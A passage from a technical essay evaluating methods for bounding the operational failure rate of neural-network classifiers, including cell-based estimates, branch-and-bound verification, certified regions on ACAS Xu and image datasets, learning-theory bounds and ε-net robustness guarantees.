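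A certificate can replace the sampling. If it covers the whole cell and the predicted label is correct, then λᵢ = 0, wherever in the cell the inputs fall. If it covers only part of the cell, the assessor can count the rest as failures, but with images the rest is almost the whole cell. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a certified ball with 99% of the cell's radius fills only 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or 0.04%, of the cell. The CIFAR-10 cells of Dong and colleagues have a radius of 0.1, about 25 brightness steps, while the certificates that Ladner and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 reach 2 or 8 steps. Dong and colleagues also tried a verifier on one cell for each of four image networks, and it proved none of the cells safe. In practice, then, the sum is built from estimates of probabilistic robustness.

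### Three cells by hand

Suppose there are only three cells, and the assessor tests 1,000 random points in each.

| Cell | Estimated share (standard deviation) | Source of the label | Errors in 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 (0.02) | Data | 0 |
| B | 0.25 (0.02) | Data | 20 |
| C | 0.05 (0.01) | The model's vote: 900 red, 100 green | 100 |

The estimated failure rate is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.010, or 1%.

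For the uncertainty, write E for an estimate and V for its variance. If all the estimates are independent, then

V[λ] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ])

The variance of a cell failure rate p estimated from n points is p(1 − p)/(n − 1). Cell A contributes nothing, B contributes 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ and C contributes 1.23 × 10⁻⁶. The standard deviation is the square root of their sum, 0.0016. Dong and colleagues treat λ as normally distributed, so the 97.5% upper bound is

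E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ] = 0.010 + 0.0032 = 1.32%

Suppose C's correct label is green. The model then gets 90% of the cell wrong instead of 10%, and the true failure rate is 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 5%, almost four times the upper bound. Or suppose the vote was right but the smoothing misplaced some of the profile, and the true shares of A and C are 0.60 and 0.15. The failure rate is then 2%, also above the bound. The formula covers neither mistake because it measures only how much the estimates would vary between random samples.

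A smaller problem is that the formula gives cell A a variance of zero because no errors were observed there. But 1,000 error-free points only bound A's failure rate at 0.3%, and a rate that high could add 0.2 percentage points to λ. Such estimation errors mostly average out over thousands of cells, but not over a handful.

The independence assumption has a larger effect when there are many cells. Shares must add up to one, so they can't be independent. More importantly, with a bandwidth of 50 cells, neighbouring shares come from almost the same bumps, so if one is too low, those around it are too. If 250 neighbouring cells contribute equally to λ and the errors in their shares move together, the standard deviation due to those errors is √250, or about 16, times what the formula gives.

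### Upper bounds below the test error

Besides the Siemens example, Dong and colleagues tried two synthetic sets of points in the square, one sparse and one dense. The dense set has 500 × 500 cells.

| Points | Test error | Average cell failure rate | Estimated λ | Published 97.5% bound | Bound recalculated from the published variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.489% | 0.490% | 0.88% |
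| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.829% | 0.832% | 1.56% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.525% | 0.525% | 0.80% |

In all three cases, the published upper bound is lower than the error rate on the test set. Dong and colleagues label one column as variance, but their published bounds match its entries only if those are standard deviations. For the Siemens example, the entry is 0.000004, and 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899, which is the published bound. The last column treats the entries as variances, which gives wider bounds, but two of the three are still well below the test error.

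Chance can't easily explain the first two rows. Dong and colleagues don't state how many test points they used, but even with only 500 in the Siemens example, a failure rate of 0.49% would produce nine or more errors in about one in a thousand test sets. In the sparse case, even with only 100 test points, the probability of such a result would be about three in a million. The dense case could be due to chance unless the test set had several thousand points.

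Dong and colleagues say that models trained on such simple data are very robust, so the average cell failure rate is lower than the test error, and the estimate of λ falls between the two because it takes the profile into account. This explains how the numbers arise but doesn't reconcile them, because the error rate on a random test set from the profile is an unbiased estimate of λ, however robust the model is. If the test error and the cell method's estimate of λ differ by more than chance allows, either the test set doesn't follow the profile or some assumption of the cell method is wrong.

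The cell labels are the most likely reason the estimate is lower than the test error. Dong and colleagues take their data for the Siemens example from the training set, of which the model misclassifies only 0.05%. If the cell labels also come from the training set, the model agrees with the label in almost every cell that contains data, and it agrees in the empty cells by construction. The estimate then measures how often the model's output changes within a cell, which is stability rather than correctness. This explanation fits the results, in which the estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse points, which leave more cells empty, and two thirds of it for the dense ones. Border cells and the wide bandwidth could also add to the gap, and the three effects can't be separated using the published figures.

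The published precision is also hard to believe. In the Siemens example, the standard deviation is less than a thousandth of the estimate. Measuring a failure rate of 0.49% that precisely by ordinary testing would require about 300 million labelled points.

### Images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can visit them all for images. Dong and colleagues use a sample of norm balls around real images instead. They first train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. These few numbers are the image's position in a latent space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation in the latent space gives each image i a weight wᵢ. The decoder rebuilds the image, and the assessor puts a ball around the result, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10,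 just under r in both cases. For k randomly chosen balls, multilevel splitting gives the failure rates λᵢ, and the estimate is the weighted average

λ ≈ Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Every ball surrounds a labelled image, so this version doesn't need the model's votes, but it covers only the neighbourhoods of images already collected, not the whole input space. Dong and colleagues note that the set of balls may be biased and that they can test only a small share of it. They rely on regular checks of the set to control the bias and on the variance to express the effect of testing few balls. Their seventh assumption is that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty, so they ignore errors in the weights and in the cell failure rates. The upper bound therefore won't reflect a poor density estimate in the latent space. The decoder also stretches some parts of the latent space more than others, so a high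 density there need not mean a high probability for a ball of pixels.

| Method and model | Test error | Average cell failure rate | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, top-ranked cells, MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
| Zhao and colleagues, top-ranked cells, CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |
| Dong and colleagues, 70,000 balls, MNIST | 2.35% | not given as a number | 0.047% |
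| Dong and colleagues, 70,000 balls, MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | not given as a number | 0.018% |
| Dong and colleagues, 25,000 balls, CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | not given as a number | 31.5% |
| Dong and colleagues, 25,000 balls, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | not given as a number | 9.7% |

For MNIST networks with the same test error, the two versions of the method give estimates that differ by a factor of 77. One estimate is above the test error and the other is a fiftieth of it. Dong and colleagues attribute the low MNIST estimate to a very uneven profile, in which a few balls have most of the weight, and the higher CIFAR-10 estimates to a flatter profile and a network that is not robust.

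Part of the difference may come from counting the profile twice. If the images are a random sample from the profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among the balls, so a plain average over the balls would be the right estimate. Weighting by density counts their frequency again. Suppose 90% of inputs are of a common kind that the model always gets right, and 10% are of a rare kind that it gets wrong 10% of the time. The true failure rate is 1%. A sample of 100 images has 90 common ones with weight 0.9 each and 10 rare ones with weight 0.1 each, so the weighted average is (10 × 0.1 × 0.1)/(90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1), or 0.12%. If models do worse on unusual images, as one would expect, this error makes them look safer than they are.

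Uneven weights also make the published upper bounds too low. The variance formula divides by k − 1 as if every ball had equal weight. If 1% of the balls carry nearly all the weight, 70,000 balls provide only about as much information as 700 equally weighted ones.

The CIFAR-10 rows depend mostly on the assumption that inputs are uniform within a cell. This means that every pixel of every incoming image is off by a random amount of up to 25 brightness steps, independently of its neighbours. A clean photograph is inside the cell, but a uniform random draw will almost never produce one. The 31.5% therefore estimates the failure rate on very noisy pictures, while the test error of 8.54% measures the error rate on ordinary ones.

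An operator with a good camera who trusted the estimate would pick the adversarially trained network, which makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered test images. But Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training could lower the estimated reliability of a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, because it reduced the detector's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80. They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle.

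### The objection to partition testing

In software testing, *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compares partition testing, which divides a program's input space into classes and tests each one, with random testing, which draws inputs from the whole space. If a program fails at rate θ overall and θᵢ in class i, then n random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ, while nᵢ tests in each class find at least one with probability 1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. In most of the simulations, the two probabilities were close, and random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing.

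Partitioning clearly helped only when it put extra tests where failures were likely, and the tester would have to know in advance where that was. Whether the inputs in a class behaved alike mattered little. Partitioning also doesn't make up for a small number of tests. By Hamlet and Taylor's figures, one passing test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, while a claim of one in a million takes millions of random tests.

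Hamlet and Taylor did not reject partitions altogether. They considered them essential for finding bugs, and the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to turn up in random tests. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) replied that partition testing is useful and that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect. One favourable case is easy to prove. If each class gets tests in proportion to its share of the profile, the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means gives

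Π (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ ≤ (1 − θ)ⁿ

so the partitioned tests are at least as likely as random ones to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The guarantee depends on knowing the shares.

The cell method avoids part of the objection by weighting each cell by its share of the profile, instead of treating one clean test per cell as evidence of reliability, and by running far more tests than people could check by hand. Hamlet and Taylor thought testing on that scale was impractical without an automatic way to judge the outputs, but r-separation provides one within labelled cells.

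Testing more points within a cell doesn't provide more independent inputs from the profile. Ten thousand noisy copies of one photograph give a precise failure rate for one cell but no information about the next photograph. If an assessor draws 10,000 labelled images at random from the profile and finds no errors anywhere in their cells, the 3/n rule implies that cells containing errors could still receive up to 0.03% of all inputs. In the worst case, the model gets all of those inputs wrong. Testing more points in the same 10,000 cells doesn't lower that figure; doing so requires more labelled images, or a reason to believe that the model behaves in unseen cells as it does in tested ones.

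## Can whole regions be proved safe, and how many would be needed?

Instead of estimating how often a model fails in a region, an assessor can try to prove that it is right everywhere in that region. Suppose there are such proofs for regions R₁ to Rₖ, which do not overlap, and let u be the probability that a random input in use falls outside all of them. Errors can then occur only outside, so

λ = P(error inside) + P(error outside) ≤ 0 + u = 1 − Σ Op(Rᵢ)

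The operational failure rate is at most the uncovered mass, u. If the proved regions receive 99% of inputs, the proofs support an upper bound of 1% but no lower, because the model could get every input in the remaining 1% wrong. Supporting a bound of one failure per million inputs requires proved regions that receive at least 99.9999% of inputs.

Estimating u requires no labels, because a computer can check whether an input lies in a proved region. If n fresh inputs from the operational profile all land in proved regions, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on u, and therefore on λ. Supporting a claim of one in a million still takes three million inputs.

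Testing can also cover the inputs outside the proved regions. If the model fails on a share b of these inputs, then λ = u × b. If u is 1%, 300 tests on such inputs without a failure lower the bound on λ from 1% to 0.01%. Reaching 0.01% by testing alone would take 30,000 labelled inputs, so in this case the proofs reduce the labelling by 99%.

All of this requires proving that the output is correct, not just constant, so someone has to know the right label for a whole region or have a formula that defines which outputs are wrong.

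### Regions around clusters of data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) builds regions from labelled data. It groups the inputs with k-means, which sorts points into k clusters around k centres. It starts with as many clusters as there are labels, then keeps splitting any cluster that contains more than one label. Each cluster's region is a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre. The method assumes that every input in this ball has the cluster's label.

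A verifier then checks each wrong label in turn, looking for an input in the ball for which the model scores that label at least as high as the right one. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the model is right throughout the ball. Ruling out only some wrong labels can still be useful. For a car, a proof that the classifier never mistakes a green light for a red one may be enough, even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

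Gopinath and colleagues tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that has become a standard test for verifiers. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For one of these networks, the researchers grouped 2.66 million labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with just one. With up to 12 hours per cluster, the verifier proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters safe and found apparent errors in six others. When the researchers narrowed the search with a criterion from the system's developers, errors remained in four of the six, and experts on the system considered these errors genuine but unimportant.

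Eighteen clusters out of 7,246 is about 0.25%, though dense clusters may receive more than their share of inputs. The proofs cover only part of each cluster. If points fill a five-dimensional ball evenly, 60% of them lie farther from the centre than the average distance. The verifier also couldn't handle straight-line distance, so it checked only the inputs whose five coordinate differences from the centre add up to no more than the radius. That diamond-shaped region fills about 5% of the ball.

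On the MNIST handwritten digits, the verifier found wrong outputs in each of the ten densest clusters. Gopinath and colleagues also acknowledge that, if the training data are not representative, the network can assign the cluster's label to part of a region where that label is wrong.

*Verification of the learned model* (Grese and Pasareanu) suggests using the proved regions as runtime guards. The system could then use the network's output for inputs inside the regions and pass all other inputs to a fallback. With this design, low coverage makes the network less useful but not less safe, because u becomes the share of inputs that the fallback handles.

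### Bounding a probability by splitting boxes

Branch and bound, the technique that verifiers use to settle single norm balls, can also bound the probability of a failure. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with one box that contains the whole input space, and repeat these steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
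2. Compute bounds on the network's output over that box.
3. If the bounds show that every input in the box is safe, add the box's probability to the safe total. If they show that every input is unsafe, add it to the unsafe total.
4. Otherwise, split the box in two and put both halves back.

The failure probability is at least the total probability of the regions proved unsafe, and at most one minus the total probability of the regions proved safe. Both bounds hold with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, and they remain valid whenever the user stops.

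Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, spread evenly over the square where both lie between 0 and 1. Its output is a + b, and any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The output runs from 0 to 2 over the whole square, so the square is undecided. Halving each side divides it into four quarters. In three of them the output never exceeds 1.5, while in the top-right quarter it runs from 1 to 2. Only that quarter can contain failures, so the failure probability is at most 0.25.

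Splitting the top-right quarter into four gives one safe box (output from 1 to 1.5), one unsafe box (from 1.5 to 2) and two undecided ones (from 1.25 to 1.75). Inputs that give exactly 1.5 have probability zero, so they don't matter.

| Width of smallest boxes | Safe total | Unsafe total | Undecided boxes | Bounds on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
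| 1/4 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 |
| 1/8 | 0.8438 | 0.0938 | 4 | 0.0938 to 0.1563 |
| 1/16 | 0.8594 | 0.1094 | 8 | 0.1094 to 0.1406 |

The true value is 0.125. From the second row on, each round halves the gap between the bounds but doubles the number of undecided boxes, because the line a + b = 1.5 always runs through some of them. Narrowing the gap to one in a million leaves about 262,000 undecided boxes.

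The method uses the operational profile only when it adds up the probabilities of the boxes. If 90% of inputs had a value of a below 0.5, the proof for the left half of the square would already lower the upper bound to 10%. Boetius and colleagues can use any distribution that gives an exact probability for every box, including many mixture models and Bayesian networks.

They applied the method to ACAS Xu networks with six layers of 50 neurons, using a desktop computer without a graphics card. The safety property requires that the network not rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

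| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate (time for another tool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

These rates are for inputs spread uniformly over the property's region. They would be operational failure rates only if real encounters had the same distribution, but aircraft don't meet at uniformly random distances, angles and speeds.

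Boetius and colleagues came closer to a real operational profile by fitting a Bayesian network to US census data. They then checked whether a small neural network that predicts high incomes gives favourable outputs to men and women at similar rates. Their method finished in under 30 minutes with up to seven inputs, but did not finish within an hour with eight. The number of inputs affected the running time far more than the size of the neural network did. With four inputs, the running time was about the same for ten neurons as for 10,000.

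The example above shows why the number of boxes grows so quickly with the number of inputs. With d inputs, the border between safe and unsafe has d − 1 dimensions, so boxes of width w leave roughly (1/w)^(d−1) of them undecided. Boxes 0.01 wide leave about 100 undecided with two inputs and about 100 million with five. The number is lower if the border is short or depends on only a few of the inputs, but no method is likely to avoid the growth in general, because computing the exact probability is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

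### Sampled boxes and polytopes

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, save time by replacing the proof for each box with a test of 3,500 random points. Their method lists a box as safe if all the points are safe and as unsafe if none are, and otherwise splits it. A box in which more than 0.5% of the volume is unsafe has at most a 0.995³⁵⁰⁰ chance of being listed as safe, or about one in 40 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, this leaves more than 99.9% confidence that every box listed as safe is at least 99.5% safe by volume.

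| Network | Inputs | Boxes listed as safe | Share of the space they cover | Safe share by another method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact, 234 min) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2,1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (a million random points) | 26.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (a million random points) | 60.6 s |

Twenty-two inputs is far more than was feasible in the census example, but the guarantee is weaker. For the ACAS Xu network, the uncovered 2.53% plus up to 0.5% of the listed boxes gives an upper bound of about 3.0%, four times the rate estimated by random sampling. The bound also holds only for uniformly distributed inputs. If the inputs in use fall mostly in the unsafe 0.5% of a listed box, the model may fail on most of them, whereas a box proved safe contributes no failures however the inputs are distributed.

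Marzari and colleagues also prove a minimum for the fraction of the safe space their method finds. If the safe space consists of boxes at least k grid steps wide and there are d inputs, the method finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, because a box that doesn't line up with the grid can lose up to one step at each end in each dimension. For k = 10, the minimum is 33% with five inputs and 0.7% with 22. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is a fraction of about 10⁻⁷⁶.

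Boxes also fit poorly against a slanted border. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides at any angle, to describe a preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given output. For each box, the method finds a linear lower bound on the score by which the network favours that output. Wherever this bound is positive, the network certainly gives the output, so the method can include part of a box that would otherwise be undecided. In the two-input example, a single cut along a + b = 1.5 would mark off all the safe inputs. Most networks are not linear, so PREMAP still has to split boxes, but it needs fewer of them.

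On nine networks from VCAS, a related collision-avoidance system, an average of 15 polytopes covered 91% of the preimage in 11 seconds. An exact method needed 131 polytopes and 106 minutes. The largest controller that Zhang and colleagues tried had two layers of 256 neurons. Covering 75% of its preimage took up to 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes, and the number of polytopes rose steeply as the target coverage approached 100%. Even if every input were safe, 75% coverage under uniform inputs could not support a claimed failure rate below 25%.

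### Why images are out of reach

Splitting each pixel's brightness range into two intervals divides the space of possible 784-pixel images into 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Each cell still spans half the brightness range in every pixel, which makes it much larger than the regions a verifier can normally prove safe for an image classifier.

*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 1,000 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons, the verifier proved 402 balls of radius 0.03 safe, but only 102 of radius 0.05. For three CIFAR-10 networks, it proved between 10 and 14 balls of radius 0.03 safe. Networks trained to be certifiable do better, but Ladner and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result from 2026, 66.0%, was for a radius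 of only 0.008.

Real images fill a tiny part of the space's volume, and almost all of the 10²³⁶ cells contain only static, so not every cell needs to be proved safe. It would be enough to prove that balls around known images are safe, provided that nearly every new image fell into one of them.

New images seem to lie much too far from the training images to fall inside the balls proved safe around them. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 0.031 or less, and Yang and colleagues found no test image closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Images of the same class can be closer, as near-duplicates are. But moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along a sharp edge by half the brightness range, so even a second picture of the same object will usually fall outside the ball.

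Indirect evidence also suggests that most CIFAR-10 test images are farther than 0.220 from every training image. Training images of other classes are all at least 0.220 away from a test image, so if any training image is closer than that, the nearest one has the same class as the test image, and copying its label gives the right answer. But copying the label of the nearest image, as measured by raw pixels, is well known to classify CIFAR-10 poorly. If most test images are indeed that far away, perfect proofs for balls of radius 0.031 around all 50,000 training images would leave u above one half.

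Some balls don't have just one correct label. For one MNIST network at radius 0.03, Afzal and colleagues examined the altered images that changed the network's output. By their counts, the new label was a reasonable reading in 79 of 695 cases, such as a 0 that also looked like a 6.

Some researchers avoid the pixel count by dividing up the latent space of an image generator instead, which has far fewer dimensions.

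### Counting cells in learning theory

Learning theory offers a bound that doesn't require a proof for every cell. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of labelled inputs into K cells. Suppose the model's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on anything else in the same cell. For failure rates, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training examples,

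failure rate ≤ training error + ε + M√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

where M is the largest possible loss, here 1.

The proof splits the difference between the failure rate and the training error into two parts. The first is the variation in loss within each cell that contains training data, which is at most ε. The second arises because cell k has probability pₖ in use but contains a share nₖ/n of the training data. The square root bounds the sum of the differences |pₖ − nₖ/n| over all cells, including those with no training data.

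This would let the developer use the training set as evidence, without a separate test, but the number of cells has to be very small. With n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the square root at 0.1 allows only about 360 cells. Each cell should contain a single label, so with ten labels there are 36 cells for each. Thirty-six cells are enough to split the brightness range of five pixels in half, ignoring the other 779. For a claim of one in a million, even a single cell would require more than seven trillion training examples, while ordinary testing would require three million test examples.

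The other term, ε, is no easier to handle. Because the loss is 0 or 1, ε is also 0 or 1. It is 0 only if the classifier is entirely right or entirely wrong within each cell that contains training data, which a verifier would have to prove cell by cell. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, point out that a single wrong prediction can make ε equal to 1, which makes the bound uninformative. They also prove that if the classes overlap, ε equals 1 even for the best possible classifier, however the cells are drawn.

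Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduce the cost of empty cells. If T is the number of cells that contain training data, their version replaces the square root with

M[(√2 + 1)√(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n]

Here K appears only inside a logarithm, which is a large improvement when most cells are empty, but it isn't enough for images. With two intervals per pixel and ten labels, K is 10 × 2⁷⁸⁴ and its logarithm is about 546. The training data must occupy at least ten cells, one for each label. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the expression is therefore at least 1.02, and a bound above 1 is useless.

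Coarser cells make this term smaller. In one experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues project each image onto three random directions and divide the result into 100 cells, fewer than 30 of which contain any of the roughly 60,000 training images. If 29 cells are occupied, the new expression gives 0.16. Xu and Mannor's original gives 0.05, so the newer bound is better only if the data occupy no more than two cells. But cells this coarse are likely to contain both images that the model gets right and images that it gets wrong, which makes ε equal to 1.

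Than and colleagues replace the single worst-case ε with an average over the cells, weighted by how many training examples each contains, so one unproved cell no longer makes the bound useless. If the model gets all its training examples right, the average is the share of those examples in cells where the model also makes errors. This is close to one minus certified accuracy, with cells in place of balls. They also give a version that uses the average variation within each cell instead of the worst case. They report that two of their bounds are often below 1 for ImageNet networks. But the average variation depends on how the model performs on unseen inputs from each cell. Estimating it takes fresh labelled data, and an assessor who has such data could test the model directly.

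*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (2025) extends Xu and Mannor's bound to examples that depend on one another, such as linked nodes in a graph, but it does not make the number of cells manageable.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) drops the robustness term and calculates error bounds for 30 ImageNet networks from the training data. For one large network with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3.

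However, the theorem cannot be correct as stated. It allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it should cover a model that memorises every training image and gets everything else wrong. If images never repeat exactly, that model has a training error of 0 and a failure rate of 1. Yet with a million training images spread evenly over 100 cells, the formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.24, with at least 90% confidence.

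The assessor can avoid this problem by calculating the bound on images not used in training, but then there is no need to divide the input space into cells. With 50,000 such images and a measured error of 20%, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives an upper bound of about 20.5% at 95% confidence.

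## Can certificates on a random sample speak for the whole distribution?

An assessor can draw inputs at random from the operational profile rather than try to prove whole regions safe. Measuring how robust the model is around each sampled input lets the assessor infer how robust it is around inputs that nobody has checked. The bound from certified accuracy supports this inference for one radius, fixed in advance. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) supports it for every radius at once, and for every level of the model's confidence.

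### Every input as a point in a plane

Blohm and colleagues use two numbers for each input x. The first, rob(x), is the distance to the nearest input with a different output label. The second, conf(x), is the model's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the winning label (the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores). Together they place the input in a plane:

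q(x) = (rob(x), conf(x))

The program that measures rob(x) is called the oracle, and it can be a verifier or an attack.

For a radius ρ and a confidence threshold κ, an input is a counterexample if its confidence is at least κ but its robustness is below ρ. If inputs are plotted by robustness and confidence, the counterexamples for one pair (ρ, κ) fill a quadrant. The confidence threshold is necessary because any classifier that uses more than one label has inputs so close to a boundary between labels that a tiny change flips them. Ideally, the model gives such inputs low confidence.

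The strict version of this property allows no counterexample anywhere in the input space. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a verifier that can prove a slightly weaker property, in which nearby inputs must share a label only if the model is confident about both. It handles networks with about 500 ReLU units, compared with 15 for the previous best method. Such a proof needs no operational profile, but image classifiers are far larger than that, so Blohm and colleagues only bound the probability of a counterexample.

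### ε-nets

If a sample contains no counterexample for some pair (ρ, κ), the corresponding quadrant may still have nonzero probability. An ε-net is a finite set of points with at least one point in every quadrant whose probability is ε or more. So if the sample is an ε-net, every quadrant without a sampled point has probability below ε.

The sample size this requires depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the quadrants can pick out every possible subset. For example, they can pick out every subset of two points with confidence 0.5 and robustness 0.01, and confidence 0.9 and robustness 0.03. Some quadrant contains both points, some contains neither, and each point is alone in some quadrant. The quadrants can't pick out every subset of three points, because any quadrant that contains both the least confident point and the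 most robust one contains all three. The dimension is therefore 2. It doesn't depend on the number of pixels, because whether an image falls in a quadrant depends only on the two numbers in q(x).

The proof that a random sample of size s is probably an ε-net uses an imaginary second sample:

1. Suppose the first sample misses a quadrant with probability ε or more. A second sample of the same size should have at least εs points there on average, and has at least half that many with probability 1 − e^(−εs/8) or more.
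2. Pool the 2s points and split them at random into two halves. If a quadrant contains at least εs/2 of the pooled points, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most 2^(−εs/2).
3. There are infinitely many quadrants, but because the dimension is 2, they pick out at most (2s)² different subsets of the 2s points. The chance that this happens for any quadrant is therefore at most (2s)² × 2^(−εs/2).
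4. Dividing by the probability in step 1 gives

Pr(the sample is not an ε-net) ≤ (2s)² 2^(−εs/2) / (1 − e^(−εs/8))

For ε = 0.0001 and s = 989,534, (2s)² is 3.9 × 10¹² and 2^(−εs/2) is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the bound is 0.005.

### The guarantee

A small probability of counterexamples means little if hardly any input reaches the confidence threshold. Blohm and colleagues therefore divide by p_min, a lower bound on the share of inputs with confidence of at least κ, which they get from the same sample. Their theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every ρ and every κ up to a limit κ_max. If the sample contains no counterexample for (ρ, κ), then

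Pr(rob(X) < ρ | conf(X) ≥ κ) < ε/p_min

Half of δ is allotted to the chance that the sample is not an ε-net, and the other half to the chance that too few inputs reach the threshold. With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is the 989,534 above and the bound is 1%. The limit κ_max is then the confidence that about 1.3% of the sampled inputs exceed, rather than the required 1%, to allow for sampling error. The same sample can give a tighter bound at lower thresholds. If half of all inputs reach κ, a probability of 0.0001 for the quadrant means that at most 0.02% of those inputs are counterexamples.

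To use the theorem, the assessor finds the smallest robustness among all sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. This radius, M(κ), rises in steps as κ increases. An operator can look up a radius for any new input from its confidence alone. But the 1% applies to all inputs with at least that confidence taken together, and may not hold for inputs right at the threshold. By a separate result, the probability that a new input is less robust than the radius for its own confidence is below ε times the number of steps, or 0.6% if M(κ) has 60 steps.

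If the assessor chooses a single pair (ρ, κ) before testing, about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample are enough for ε = 0.0001 and an error probability of 0.005, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule. The ε-net needs 19 times as many inputs, but it lets the assessor choose ρ and κ after seeing the results.

As a compromise, an assessor could fix a grid of 10,000 pairs and divide the error probability among them, which takes about 145,000 inputs. For any other pair, the assessor can use the result of the nearest grid pair with a larger radius and a lower threshold. Most of the inputs the ε-net requires are therefore needed to avoid rounding to the grid.

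### 230 runs

Blohm and colleagues tested the guarantee on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, half of them adversarially trained. The largest had about 9.5 million parameters. As oracles they used an attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and a verifier, auto_LiRPA. Because the verifier is slower, they ran it with ε = 0.0025 and p_min = 0.05, which requires 31,635 images and gives a bound of 5%. Runs took from 12 seconds to about five hours.

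They then checked each guarantee against 10,000 unused test images in two ways. One check looked for any confidence threshold at which the share of counterexamples exceeded the bound. The other counted the images that were less robust than the radius for their own confidence. Of 230 runs, 211 were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 came from four groups:

| Network | Training | Oracle | Inconsistent runs | Highest share of counterexamples | Bound |
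|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, MNIST | Adversarial | Attack | 6 of 25 | 1.65% | 1% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Adversarial | Verifier | 2 of 15 | 0.34% | 5% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Standard | Attack | 8 of 25 | 0.14% | 1% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | Attack | 3 of 25 | 1.70% | 1% |

In the second and third rows, the share of counterexamples is well within the bound, so those runs seem to have failed only the other check.

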